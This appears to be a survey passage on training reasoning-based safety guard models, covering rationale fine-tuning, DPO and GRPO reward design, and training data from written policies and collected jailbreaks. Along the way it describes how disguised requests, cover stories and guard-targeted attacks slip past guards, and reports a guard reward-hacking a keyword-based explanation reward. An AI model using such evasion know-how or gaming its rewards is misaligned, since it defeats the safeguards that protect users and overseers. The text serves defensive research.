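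Stating an intent did not by itself protect the assistants. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the 500 harmless requests with their intents, it stated intents but remained easy to jailbreak. Its answers became less harmful as the researchers added disguised harmful requests, and 60 of these gave most of the benefit. Llama evidently needed examples that connected a disguise to the request behind it. The researchers also trained a Llama model that had no prior chat training on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, once with intents and once without. The version with intents resisted PAIR much better and refused fewer harmless requests.

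### How rationales fail

A guard can learn to copy the wording of its teacher's analysis without learning to analyze requests. The teacher for Intent-FT had instructions to end each analysis with a set phrase about the main intent. When Yeo and colleagues examined the trained model's internal states, they found the same stock openings, such as "First, I need to", forming for both harmful and harmless requests, so a reviewer can learn nothing about the request from those words.

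One example that Shen and colleagues present as a success has a similar problem. A user asks where to find Princess Mononoke's tax records. The rationale includes the possibility that the user is doing research and a warning about attempts to access private financial data, but omits that the records don't exist because she is a character in an animated film. The guard still labels the request "borderline unharmful", which counts as correct, and rewrites it to ask for legal ways to obtain the records.

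A rationale can also lead a guard to a harmless reading of a harmful request. For a reason-first guard, the probability of labelling a request safe is a weighted average over the analyses it might write:

P(safe | x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × P(safe | x, r)

Suppose a guard explains a disguised request as harmless 10% of the time, and its verdict matches its explanation 95% of the time. It labels the request safe with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. If an attacker finds a wording that the guard explains as harmless 60% of the time, that probability rises to 59%, even though the verdict still matches the explanation 95% of the time. An innocent-sounding cover story may be enough to cause this, and training on rationales that always list a possible good intention gives the guard practice at finding one.

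Yeo and colleagues found that assistants prompted to analyse a request's intent often missed the hidden harm. The assistants then answered in the style the attack had set up, despite reminders about safety. They had not been trained to decode disguises, so a guard with that training may make the mistake less often.

In other cases, a model analyzes the request correctly but still gives the wrong output. After Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on harmful answers, it could still identify a request as harmful and then comply with it. Explanations produced after the verdict can also contradict it. One annotator checked 100 of the explanations that Islam and colleagues reconstructed from LR-GUARD's slots, and in 15 of them the conclusion contradicted the guard's label. An operator using these explanations to review blocked requests would sometimes read an argument for allowing the request.

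Rationales may also persuade people. Liu and colleagues took cases in which GuardReasoner's verdict differed from a benchmark's label and asked three annotators to label them again, showing them the guard's verdict and explanation. On the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's average F1 rose from 84.1 to 91.0, while the average for Llama Guard 3, Meta's label-only guard, rose from 63.3 to 65.7. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the annotators reviewed only cases that counted as GuardReasoner's errors, so every label they changed to match its verdict raised its score. To find out how many of the changes came from the explanations, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with annotators who see only the requests and answers.

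## Reinforcement learning on hard and adversarial examples

A guard trained on a teacher's rationales sees only analyses that end in the right label. Preference training and reinforcement learning also use the guard's own mistakes. With these methods, the guard learns most from inputs that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. In published tests, they reduce errors on familiar kinds of input and make the guard's written reasoning more useful, but there is little evidence on how well they work against new attacks.

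### Finding the hard examples

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so a guard can write a different analysis each time it reads the same request. Suppose a request asks for a film scene containing a workable plan to steal a tiger, and developers sample eight answers from the guard. Six label the request "unsafe" because it asks for a workable plan, and two label it "safe" because it asks for fiction. The mixed verdicts show that the request lies near the guard's decision boundary, where a modest change in the weights can change the verdict.

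Liu and colleagues used this kind of test to choose examples for the second stage of GuardReasoner's training. They sampled several outputs for each training input, with settings that made the outputs vary, and kept the input if at least one output was correct and at least one was wrong. They also trained three more guards on different subsets of the data and added the inputs on which those guards gave mixed verdicts. The guard trained on this larger pool outperformed a guard trained only on its own hard examples.

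From each hard example, the researchers picked one correct and one wrong output at random and trained the guard with a weighted form of DPO. The loss on one pair is

L = −α log σ(A − B)

- A is β × log(P / P_ref) for the correct output, where P is its probability under the guard in training and P_ref its probability under a frozen copy.
- B is the same quantity for the wrong output.
- β sets how strongly training holds the guard to the frozen copy.
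- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- α is the weight of the example.

An input's weight α is 1 plus a term between −γ and γ, where γ is less than 1. This term is the number of wrong outputs minus the number of correct ones, rescaled to fit that range. With eight outputs, a linear scale and an invented γ of 0.2, an input with one wrong output would have a weight of 0.8, and an input with seven wrong outputs would have a weight of 1.2.

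This stage added only 0.8 points to the average F1 of the largest GuardReasoner. The selection rule may limit the gain against attacks, because it drops any input that the guard always gets wrong, since there is no correct output to prefer. Training therefore leaves out a disguised attack that fools the guard every time, unless one of the three extra guards labels it correctly at least once.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

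GRPO does not need pairs. It expresses each answer's score relative to its group as a number called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the answers to the same input. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and a separate penalty keeps the guard from drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself.

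In the tiger example, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Six of the eight are correct, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or −1.73. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
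|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so easy examples provide no training signal for the guard's verdicts. GRPO therefore focuses training on hard examples without a separate selection step, although the guard must still generate eight answers to each easy input.

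The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are wrong. If a guard labels a disguised request correctly 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing a correct answer. At 1%, the chance is 8%. GRPO therefore learns most slowly from the disguises that work best, which are the ones an adversarial trainer most wants to use. Larger groups help (at 1%, a group of 64 has a 47% chance), and so does supervised training that gets the guard to succeed occasionally.

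### What the rewards count

The simplest reward scheme comes from Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*. They took a general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained it by GRPO on about 10,000 labelled public examples, with no supervised stage. The prompt lists the safety categories and tells the guard to reason before it gives a verdict. The reward is

r = α × format + (1 − α) × verdict

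where each term is 1 or 0, and the verdict term counts only if the format is right. A wrong verdict in the right format still earns α, but a correct verdict in the wrong format earns nothing.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, added a reward for naming the violated category. They trained on 19 different lists of rules with 167 policies in total, and varied which policies appeared in the prompt, so that the guard had to read them. Their reward is

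r = format × (α₁ × verdict + α₂ × category)

with α₁ and α₂ adding up to 1. Multiplying by the format score means that a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. If both weights were 0.5, a correct verdict with the wrong category would earn 0.5. The format score drops from 1 to 0.5 when the guard keeps writing at length after its rationale, and to 0 when it breaks the output format, mixes languages or repeats itself too much.

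The language rule is meant to prevent language mixing, which reinforcement learning can cause. Before guard training, about 1% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a newer base model, mixed English and Chinese. After training with RSafe's method, 25% did. A reward for the verdict does not depend on the language of the rationale, so nothing discouraged the mixing. With the language rule, 16% of answers were still mixed. The share fell to 0.04% when Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 1,383 rationales from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

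Much of the improvement in naming categories came from the prompt. With the Qwen2.5 model and RSafe's prompt and rewards, the guard named the right category 30% of the time on familiar rule lists. Keeping the same rewards but using a prompt that varied the policies and asked for the category raised this to 67%. Adding the category reward and the supervised stage raised it to 78%.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, used a language model to judge the whole output of their guard, GuardAdvisor. The guard gives a label and then an explanation, which the system adds to the request as advice for the assistant instead of blocking the request. The judge gives a reward of 1 only if the output contains exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and a reference explanation.

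### Misses and false alarms

All three rewards penalise misses and false alarms equally. An operator worried about weapons might want to penalise misses more, but with the standard GRPO formula a larger penalty can have no effect. All the answers in a group concern one input with one correct label, so the wrong answers are either all misses or all false alarms. Suppose the reward for a miss is −1 instead of 0. With six of eight answers correct, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger penalty.

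RSafe, GSPR and GuardAdvisor all use a version of the formula that subtracts the mean but omits the division. In that version, the larger penalty would double the advantages, from +0.25 and −0.75 to +0.50 and −1.50. Developers who keep the division can instead give harmful inputs more weight after computing the advantages, or change the mix of training data.

Huang and colleagues found that supervised training made their guard too cautious, and that adding more supervised examples made this worse. They then applied GRPO to data that included collections of harmless examples that were not used in supervised training. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting an answer as correct only if its explanation also agrees with the label.

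| Training | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0 | 97.8 |
| GRPO with 1 new harmless collection | 75.2 | 96.0 |
| GRPO with 7 new harmless collections | 87.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1 | 86.0 |

Errors on harmless inputs fell from 31% to 5%, but the final guard let through far more harmful requests, with errors on harmful inputs rising from 2% to 14%. The average improved, and this may be a good tradeoff for a general chatbot, but the earlier, more cautious guard might be the better starting point for a system that has to stop weapons instructions.

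### Gains on familiar tests and on new ones

The clearest gains appear on tests that resemble the training data. Zheng and colleagues trained RSafe on examples from the training sets of six benchmarks, then tested it on those benchmarks. Its average F1 was 81.8, compared with 69.6 for the same model before reinforcement learning and 71.5 for a version without reasoning. The gap between RSafe and the version without reasoning is stronger evidence for writing a rationale than Na's results, in which reasoning and label-only guards scored nearly the same.

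The largest gain was on XSTest, where most of the answers the guard checks are harmless. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 97.0%, and F1 from 37.4 to 81.6. These figures imply that the guard caught about as many harmful answers before training as after, so nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on the requests in WildGuardTest, which they had kept out of training, and compared it with guards released before the dataset existed. The table shows F1 scores, and for the last row, the prompt listed WildGuardTest's own harm categories.

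| Guard | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.2 | 60.9 | 77.2 |
| RSafe | 84.5 | 66.8 | 77.2 |
| RSafe with the test's categories | 89.9 | 71.7 | 82.3 |

RSafe did worse than Llama Guard 3 on plain requests and slightly better on disguised ones. The F1 scores and corresponding accuracies imply that, per 100 disguised requests, RSafe caught about two more harmful ones and wrongly flagged about two fewer harmless ones. The comparison omits RSafe before reinforcement learning, so this advantage could come from the base model or the prompt.

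Reinforcement learning did not bring RSafe up to the accuracy of WildGuard, a label-only guard trained on data from the same collection as this test. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard scored 88.9 and RSafe scored 77.2. WildGuard also had several times as much training data, so its familiarity with the collection does not explain the whole difference.

Li and colleagues tested their guard on four datasets with policies that were not in its training. Guard training raised average verdict accuracy from 86.9% to 92.8% for Qwen2.5, but only from 92.7% to 93.1% for Qwen3-8B, because the untrained Qwen3-8B was already nearly as good. The share of correct categories rose by 25 points for Qwen2.5 and by three for Qwen3-8B. The benefit on new harm categories therefore depends heavily on the base model's existing ability and may shrink as base models improve. These datasets test how the guard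 handles unfamiliar policies and do not measure its resistance to new ways of disguising harmful content.

### Whether reasoning first begins to help

A guard can produce a rationale without using it well. The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* tested whether GRPO changes this, using 2 million training examples. One version had supervised training only, and the other went through GRPO afterwards. The reward was 0.5 for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict, another 0.5 for the right category, and a penalty of 0.2 for bad formatting. They ran each version in both orders, with the verdict first and with the explanation first. The full results, in F1, were:

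| Test | Supervised, verdict first | Supervised, reasons first | GRPO, verdict first | GRPO, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Answers | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual requests | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual answers | 78.51 | 76.42 | 78.21 | 78.55 |
| Attacks, requests | 93.66 | 92.47 | 93.79 | 94.09 |
| Attacks, answers | 83.79 | 82.10 | 83.86 | 83.55 |
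| Safe completion, requests | 89.32 | 88.58 | 89.91 | 90.53 |
| Safe completion, answers | 53.87 | 53.17 | 54.93 | 54.76 |

The last two rows come from a benchmark that tests whether a guard recognises constructive, harmless content. After supervised training alone, explaining first lowered the score in all eight rows, by 1.4 points on average. After GRPO, explaining first raised it in six of the eight. The gain was 2.9 points on multilingual requests, and the difference in each of the other seven rows was well under one point.

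GRPO improved the reasons-first scores by 2.2 points on average and the verdict-first scores by 0.4. Part of the larger gain may come from practice with the reasons-first format, because the supervised stage was designed around verdict-first answers and may have given the guard little experience of explaining first. In that case, GRPO partly corrected a weakness left by the supervised stage.

GRPO made little difference on attacks. On disguised requests, the best result with it was 94.09, compared with 93.66 for the verdict-first guard without it. The developers decided that this gain did not justify the extra delay and complexity, so the released model uses supervised training alone.

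*AdaGuard*, from the bank Capital One, instead trains the guard to decide when reasoning is worth the time. The guard reads an input with a list of policies and gives a separate verdict on each. For each policy, it first predicts whether the decision is hard and writes an analysis only if it is. To create the difficulty labels, the developers measured how often repeated verdicts from three other models agreed. In the supervised stage, the guard trains on each example in three forms: with no reasoning, with reasoning on every policy, and with reasoning only on the hard ones.

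The examples for GRPO are slightly harder than those for supervised training, with more policies per input. The reward has separate parts for format, correct verdicts and the decision to reason. The developers standardise each part within the group before adding them, because a part that varies a lot, such as formatting, could otherwise outweigh the verdicts. The model is penalised 1.5 for skipping the analysis on a hard policy, and much less for an unnecessary analysis on an easy one.

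They tested one trained guard, built on a small Gemma 4 model, in all three modes. The middle columns give F1 scores.

| Mode | WildGuard's test | Held-out policies | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 84.6 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning on every policy | 86.3 | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| Reasoning when the guard predicts a hard case | 83.6 | 88.2 | 7.5 |

The developers reserved 20 categories for the held-out policies before generating any training data. On these policies, selective reasoning scored as well as constant reasoning and took about two thirds as long. On WildGuard's test, which mixes plain and disguised inputs, selective reasoning scored lower than no reasoning, possibly because some disguised requests look easy and the guard skips the analysis when the disguise is working. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful behaviour, all three modes scored at least 99.0, so that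 test cannot distinguish between them.

All of these tests used fixed prompts, with no attacker who adjusted to the guard.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A reward that depends only on the verdict gives a sound rationale and a bad one the same score if both end in the right label. Suppose two of the six correct answers about the tiger heist give a poor reason: "Film scenes are a common disguise, so this is unsafe." Those answers also get an advantage of +0.58, and because the advantage applies to every token, GRPO makes that reasoning more probable. The guard might then flag the harmless scene about the two thieves. GuardReasoner's preference pairs have the same weakness, because Liu and colleagues chose the better output by its label.

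Harmless film scenes in the training data can correct this, but only if there are enough of them, because the poor reason gets a negative advantage on those scenes. If 95 of every 100 film scenes are harmful, a guard that flags every film scene still earns the full verdict reward on 95. GuardAdvisor's training collection contains about 53,000 jailbreaks, all labelled harmful.

Scoring the explanation also risks reward hacking, in which the guard learns to satisfy the scoring rule without giving a good explanation. Huang and colleagues first tried a reward based on keywords shared between the guard's output and a reference text. The reward rose almost to its maximum within the first six training steps, but some high-scoring outputs labelled a request harmful while the explanation argued that it was harmless. The researchers therefore used the judge model instead.

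The judge can detect a contradiction, but not whether the explanation led to the verdict. In GuardAdvisor the explanation could not have led to the verdict, because the verdict comes first. A guard might recognise a jailbreak by its familiar wording and then write a plausible explanation about the harm, and the judge would give it the full score.

*AdaGuard* comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning itself. Whenever the guard writes an analysis during training in its selective mode, *AdaGuard* samples a second verdict on the same policy without an analysis. The scheme rewards analyses that correct an error and penalises those that introduce one. It also subtracts 0.75 when both verdicts are wrong. When both are right, it gives 1 for a hard case and 0.8 for an easy one, where the analysis was probably unnecessary.

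This comparison measures whether the verdict changed, and a bad argument can change a wrong verdict to a right one. The developers therefore multiply the correctness reward by a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning. This lowers the reward for a bad argument that leads to the right verdict, provided the judge recognises it as bad. If the judge rates "film scenes are a common disguise" as a good reason, the guard still gets a high reward for it.

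## Training data from written policies and from known attacks

Developers draw a guard model's training examples from two main sources. Known-attack data consists of jailbreaks that people have used, or close imitations of them. It shows the guard how attackers really disguise harmful requests, but only includes methods that someone has recorded. Policy-grounded data consists of examples that a language model writes from a safety policy. These can cover every harm the policy lists, including those no user has asked about yet, but they may look nothing like what an attacker would write. Most developers mix the two, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

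### Collecting attacks

WildJailbreak is a large public collection of known-attack data, which Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They searched logs of real conversations with chatbots for jailbreak tactics and grouped what they found into about 5,700 kinds. A language model then combined several tactics at a time with plain harmful requests to write new disguised ones. The finished collection has about 262,000 requests, each with a suitable answer:

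| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Disguised | 83,000 | 79,000 |

The disguised harmless requests use the same kinds of framing as the harmful ones.

Recombining the collection's 5,700 tactics can only produce attacks built from what people had tried by the time of the logs. Those people were mostly trying to get past an assistant's own safety training, so attacks that specifically target a separate guard, such as scattering fragments of a request through innocent text, are probably rare in the logs.

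Training on successful attacks may also generalize poorly. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on jailbreaks that had worked and found that the training did not reliably transfer to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They also warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

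### From a policy to a classifier

These difficulties led Sharma and colleagues to start from a written policy instead. Their guards are not reasoning-based, but their pipeline is the best-documented example of policy-grounded training, and a developer could use the same data for a guard that reasons. It has five steps:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing certain chemicals, and permits topics such as school laboratory procedures and the chemistry of cooking.
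2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that span the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the operator's standing instructions, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also combine these changes.
4. They add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors instead of customers.
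5. They fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.

Step 3 adds known attacks, so the resulting data is based on written policies and includes known disguises. The request guard also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the assistant, whatever the code is for.

The permitted list even includes counterfeiting money and running phishing scams, because the researchers wanted the guard to stop only chemical weapons and ignore other crimes. A general-purpose guard would need the opposite label on these examples, so the training data is of little use without its policy.

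The answer guard has to judge an answer that is still being written. Each training answer has one label y, harmful or harmless, and the guard learns to predict that label after every token. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

L = λ × N + sum over t from 1 to T of B(y, p_t)

- p_t is the guard's probability, after token t, that the complete answer is harmful.
- B is −ln of the probability that the guard gives to the correct label.
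- N is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, included to limit overfitting, and λ is its weight.

At the start of training, p_t is the guard's score at token t alone. The researchers gradually replace it with the highest score so far, completing the change three quarters of the way through training. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 (invented numbers). In use, the guard would have cut the answer off at the second token, so the low third score would come too late. The loss at the third token is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, using the current score, and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, using the highest score so far. Using the highest score therefore penalizes an early false alarm much more. The researchers phase it in because it can make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

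### What the ablations show

Sharma and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one ingredient and retrain to see how much it contributed. They measured the share of jailbreak attempts that each classifier caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Larger training sets increased this share substantially. Adding more kinds of variation generally increased it too, in an experiment that used a quarter of the training text. Larger classifiers also caught more attempts, and for requests, they had a smaller gap between their catch rates on familiar and unfamiliar disguises.

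Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the guards had the same pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Harmless examples help a guard catch attacks because they train it to score harmless questions low, which lets the operator lower the blocking threshold. If a guard gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the operator has to set a high threshold to avoid blocking them, and attacks with middling scores get through.

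The researchers also split the list into harmless chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, and harmless requests outside chemistry. Leaving out any of the three made the guards worse, especially the answer guard. In early experiments, they reduced false positives further by adding categories that a previous version had wrongly blocked and retraining.

They tested the finished system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose disguises did not appear in training, including some designed to beat guards, and it refused over 95%. This is good evidence that the guards can handle new disguises, but all the attempts asked one of ten chemical-weapons questions that the policy clearly covers, so the test provides little evidence about harms at the edge of the policy. The researchers also set the two guards' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak collection. If that collection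 included the held-out attempts, the test was not fully independent, although tuning only two thresholds allows little overfitting.

The answer guard did better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The requests were new, but the answers to them may have resembled those in training. Some of the new jailbreaks also caused the assistant to give garbled answers, which looked suspicious. A developer who cannot predict how attackers will word their requests may therefore gain more from training on answers than on requests.

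None of these ablations separates the effect of the policy from the effect of the known attacks. That would require removing only the known jailbreaks from step 3 while keeping the translations and rewordings. The closest evidence comes from automated red-teaming, in which a model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers found that this data helped an earlier version of the system, but they left it out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

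### Getting the labels right

Noisy labels are a general problem for policy-grounded data. A model told to write an example that narrowly breaks a rule may write one that narrowly complies, so the example gets the wrong label. These borderline cases are where the guard most needs correct labels. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between models to catch such errors. The method starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model lists the ways cases under the rule can vary, picks one, and writes a borderline example for a chosen label, with a justification.

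A second model then defends the label and never changes its position. A panel of judges evaluates the arguments over several rounds, and the example enters the training set only if every judge accepts the label. Otherwise, the generator rewrites the example to address the objections, up to a fixed number of times.

One rule covers customers who send the same message three times. The generator wrote a conversation that was meant not to count as repetition. In it, a customer asks whether adding parts to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, then whether removing them lowers it. One judge objected that these were all versions of the same question, so the generator replaced one with a question about cashing out early. The new label is much more likely to be correct, but the example is also much easier to classify. Requiring every judge to agree probably removes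 some of the hard cases the method was meant to create.

The table gives accuracy on test cases that people wrote or curated, for guards with and without BARRED training.

| Model | Repeated messages | Location privacy | Research plans | Health rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, untrained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3B, trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
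| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Training raised the smallest GPT model from near chance on two of the rules to the level of GPT-5 mini or above. Some of the leads are tiny. The 0.02 lead on repeated messages amounts to about three of 158 cases. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is more informative, because a 3-billion-parameter model with synthetic training matched or beat this much larger reasoning-based guard on all four rules. The trained models output only labels. Mazza and Levi generate a justification for every example but do not train on it, although they suggest it could serve as a rationale.

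None of the four tests contains jailbreaks. They show that a guard can learn a rule from generated examples, which is necessary but not sufficient for catching disguised violations of that rule.

### Near misses

Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) builds its training set from pairs, in which each harmful example is paired with a near miss, a harmless example that closely resembles it. The guard protects AI agents, which run code and use other tools, and it can write an analysis before its verdict or give a quick score without one. Its policy defines 185 kinds of risk. The developers gave each definition to 74 open language models and asked for pairs that share surface features but differ in risk. A hypothetical pair is "Delete every backup on the zoo's server" and "List the backups on the zoo's server that are old enough to delete".

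The developers then filtered the data in several ways:

- A separate model labelled every example, and they discarded those on which it disagreed with the generator.
- Like Shen and colleagues, they removed near-duplicates only within each group, risky or harmless, which preserved the pairs.
- They used some of the risky examples as seeds for a second round of generation.
- They translated the English examples into other languages, 133 languages in all, and dropped translations whose label changed.
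- A larger model checked everything that remained.

This left 935,405 requests, of which 508,675 were harmless, and 274,034 answers.

The policy includes a section on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. That section names techniques such as role-play and obfuscation, and it accounts for over 106,000 of the requests. A policy that lists attack techniques produces data similar to known-attack data. No one has to collect the attacks, but someone has to update the list when a new family of attacks appears.

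The largest version of the guard, with 9 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 96.95 in reasoning mode on requests from the developers' own test set, and 91.29 on a test set adapted from five public collections. The best competing guard scored 84.76 and 84.67. The developers generated their own test set with the same four-stage method as the training data, though with different prompts, so the second test is more informative.

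F1 doesn't show how differently the guard treats harmless requests in the two tests. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of them in the first test and about a third in the second. Recall hardly changed, at 98.6% and 97.6%. The pairs were supposed to prevent false alarms, and they seem to have done so mainly for near misses like those in training. The second test is hard, though. Its harmless requests come from collections built around attacks, and a vote among seven models decided their labels. The best competitor flagged nearly three quarters of those harmless requests.

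It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the pairs, because all the ablations in *SingGuard-NSFA* keep them. One ablation trained guards on the first round of generated examples, on the second round, or on both, and the 9-billion-parameter guard scored 90.23, 91.37 and 91.29, respectively, on the outside test. Using both rounds doubled the data from about 450,000 requests to over 900,000 but did not improve on the second round alone. Reasoning also added little, since the quick scores, which use the same trained model, reached an F1 of 91.23 on the outside test.

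Paired examples can also show which harms a guard's training has missed. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test set from such pairs. They collected over 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and social media, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. Lightly restricted models wrote examples that break each rule, then rewrote them to keep the topic but comply with the rule. The test set has over 100,000 items, some with added text designed to mislead the guard.

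The researchers tested 19 guards. WildGuard, whose training data includes many jailbreaks, caught 88.3% of the unsafe items about online communities but only 50.3% of those about generating code. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act. Such gaps partly reflect differences in policy, because a guard trained on one company's list of harms can't be expected to enforce a European regulation. But they also illustrate why jailbreak examples alone aren't enough, since a guard that recognizes the request behind every jailbreak will still allow that request if it hasn't learned that the underlying act is forbidden.

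The test set also covers the opposite weakness. Kang and colleagues report that the guards remained vulnerable when a search program optimised the misleading text against them, and resisted better when the harm was severe.

### Training without attack examples

If a model already knows that an act is harmful, it might learn to reject disguised requests for it without seeing any disguises in training. The evidence for this comes from a defence inside the assistant. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the assistant's weights unchanged and adjust some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each chosen head, the defence multiplies the output by a positive number:

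new output = α × old output

The head has more influence when α is above 1 and less when it is below 1. A small function sets α separately at each token of the prompt. Training fits these functions and selects which 20% of the heads to adjust at the same time.

In the main experiment, the researchers used only 30 training examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The harmful ones were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks from GCG, a program that searches for a string of text to add to a request. With this defence, five assistants rejected an average of 96.58% of 2,115 harmful prompts, compared with 71% without it. The prompts covered nine attack types, six of which did not appear in training.

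The researchers then trained the defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, without any jailbreaks. They tested it against two attacks that adapted to the defended assistants: PAIR, which Yeo and colleagues also used, and a version of GCG. The table gives the percentage of 235 harmful requests that were rejected.

| Assistant | GCG, no defence | GCG, defended | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, defended |
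|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.3 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 35.3 | 87.7 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.9 | 90.2 | 47.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.5 | 97.0 | 57.9 | 89.4 |

The average rejection rate rose from 59% to 85%, so training on plain requests transferred to disguised ones. The difference between 97% and 85% doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the jailbreaks, because the 97% comes from fixed prompts and the 85% from attackers who kept adjusting. To measure that effect, the researchers would have to run the same attackers against the versions trained with and without jailbreaks.

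The result may not apply to guards. All five assistants could already refuse harmful requests, and Obidov and colleagues used the assistants' own refusals as the training targets. Thirty examples were probably enough because the defence only had to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. A guard lacks that tendency if its developers build it from a model without safety training, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. They found that a model with safety training made a worse classifier, probably because that training had already shaped what it treated as harmful. It might, for instance, flag all talk of explosives when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

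A guard built from an ordinary chat model starts with some ability to recognise harm. Several reasoning-based guards are built this way, including those NVIDIA trained.

### How many examples, and which kind

Sreedhar and colleagues tested how much data such a guard needs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on random subsets of WildGuard's training data, with a rationale added to each example. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote the rationales after being given the correct labels. The researchers read 100 of them, found problems such as repetition and explicit mentions of the given label, and filtered out or regenerated the faulty ones. The table gives the average F1 on standard safety benchmarks, over four random subsets of each size.

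| Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

Beyond 5,000 examples, more data made almost no difference. Guards trained on smaller sets did worse partly because they got too little training. Each guard went through its data five times, so the one with 500 examples got a tenth as much training as the one with 5,000. When the researchers matched the amount of training by going through the 500 examples 50 times, the guard scored 0.828.

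Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes guards more data-efficient. However, their main results include no label-only guard trained on 5,000 examples, and such a guard might level off at the same point. They measured average F1 on benchmarks where many of the requests are plain, while Sharma and colleagues, who saw gains from larger datasets, measured the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between their findings, since a guard may learn what is harmful from a few thousand examples but need many more to recognise disguised harmful requests.

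The same study partly compares kinds of training data. WildGuard's training set contains many jailbreaks and role-play prompts, while Aegis 2.0, another public collection, has simpler requests. Two reasoning guards with the same base model, each trained on 5,000 examples from one collection, scored 0.842 and 0.841 on the standard benchmarks and 0.871 and 0.859 on custom policies. The researchers take these similar scores as a sign that reasoning makes a guard less sensitive to the kind of prompts it trains on. But the original label-only guards trained on the two collections also scored nearly the same, at 0.832 and 0.837, so reasoning may not explain the similarity.

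Near-equal averages suggest that a guard can perform about as well on ordinary tests without training on many jailbreaks. They don't show whether it can also perform as well under attack without that training, because the average combines several benchmarks and only some of them focus on disguised requests.

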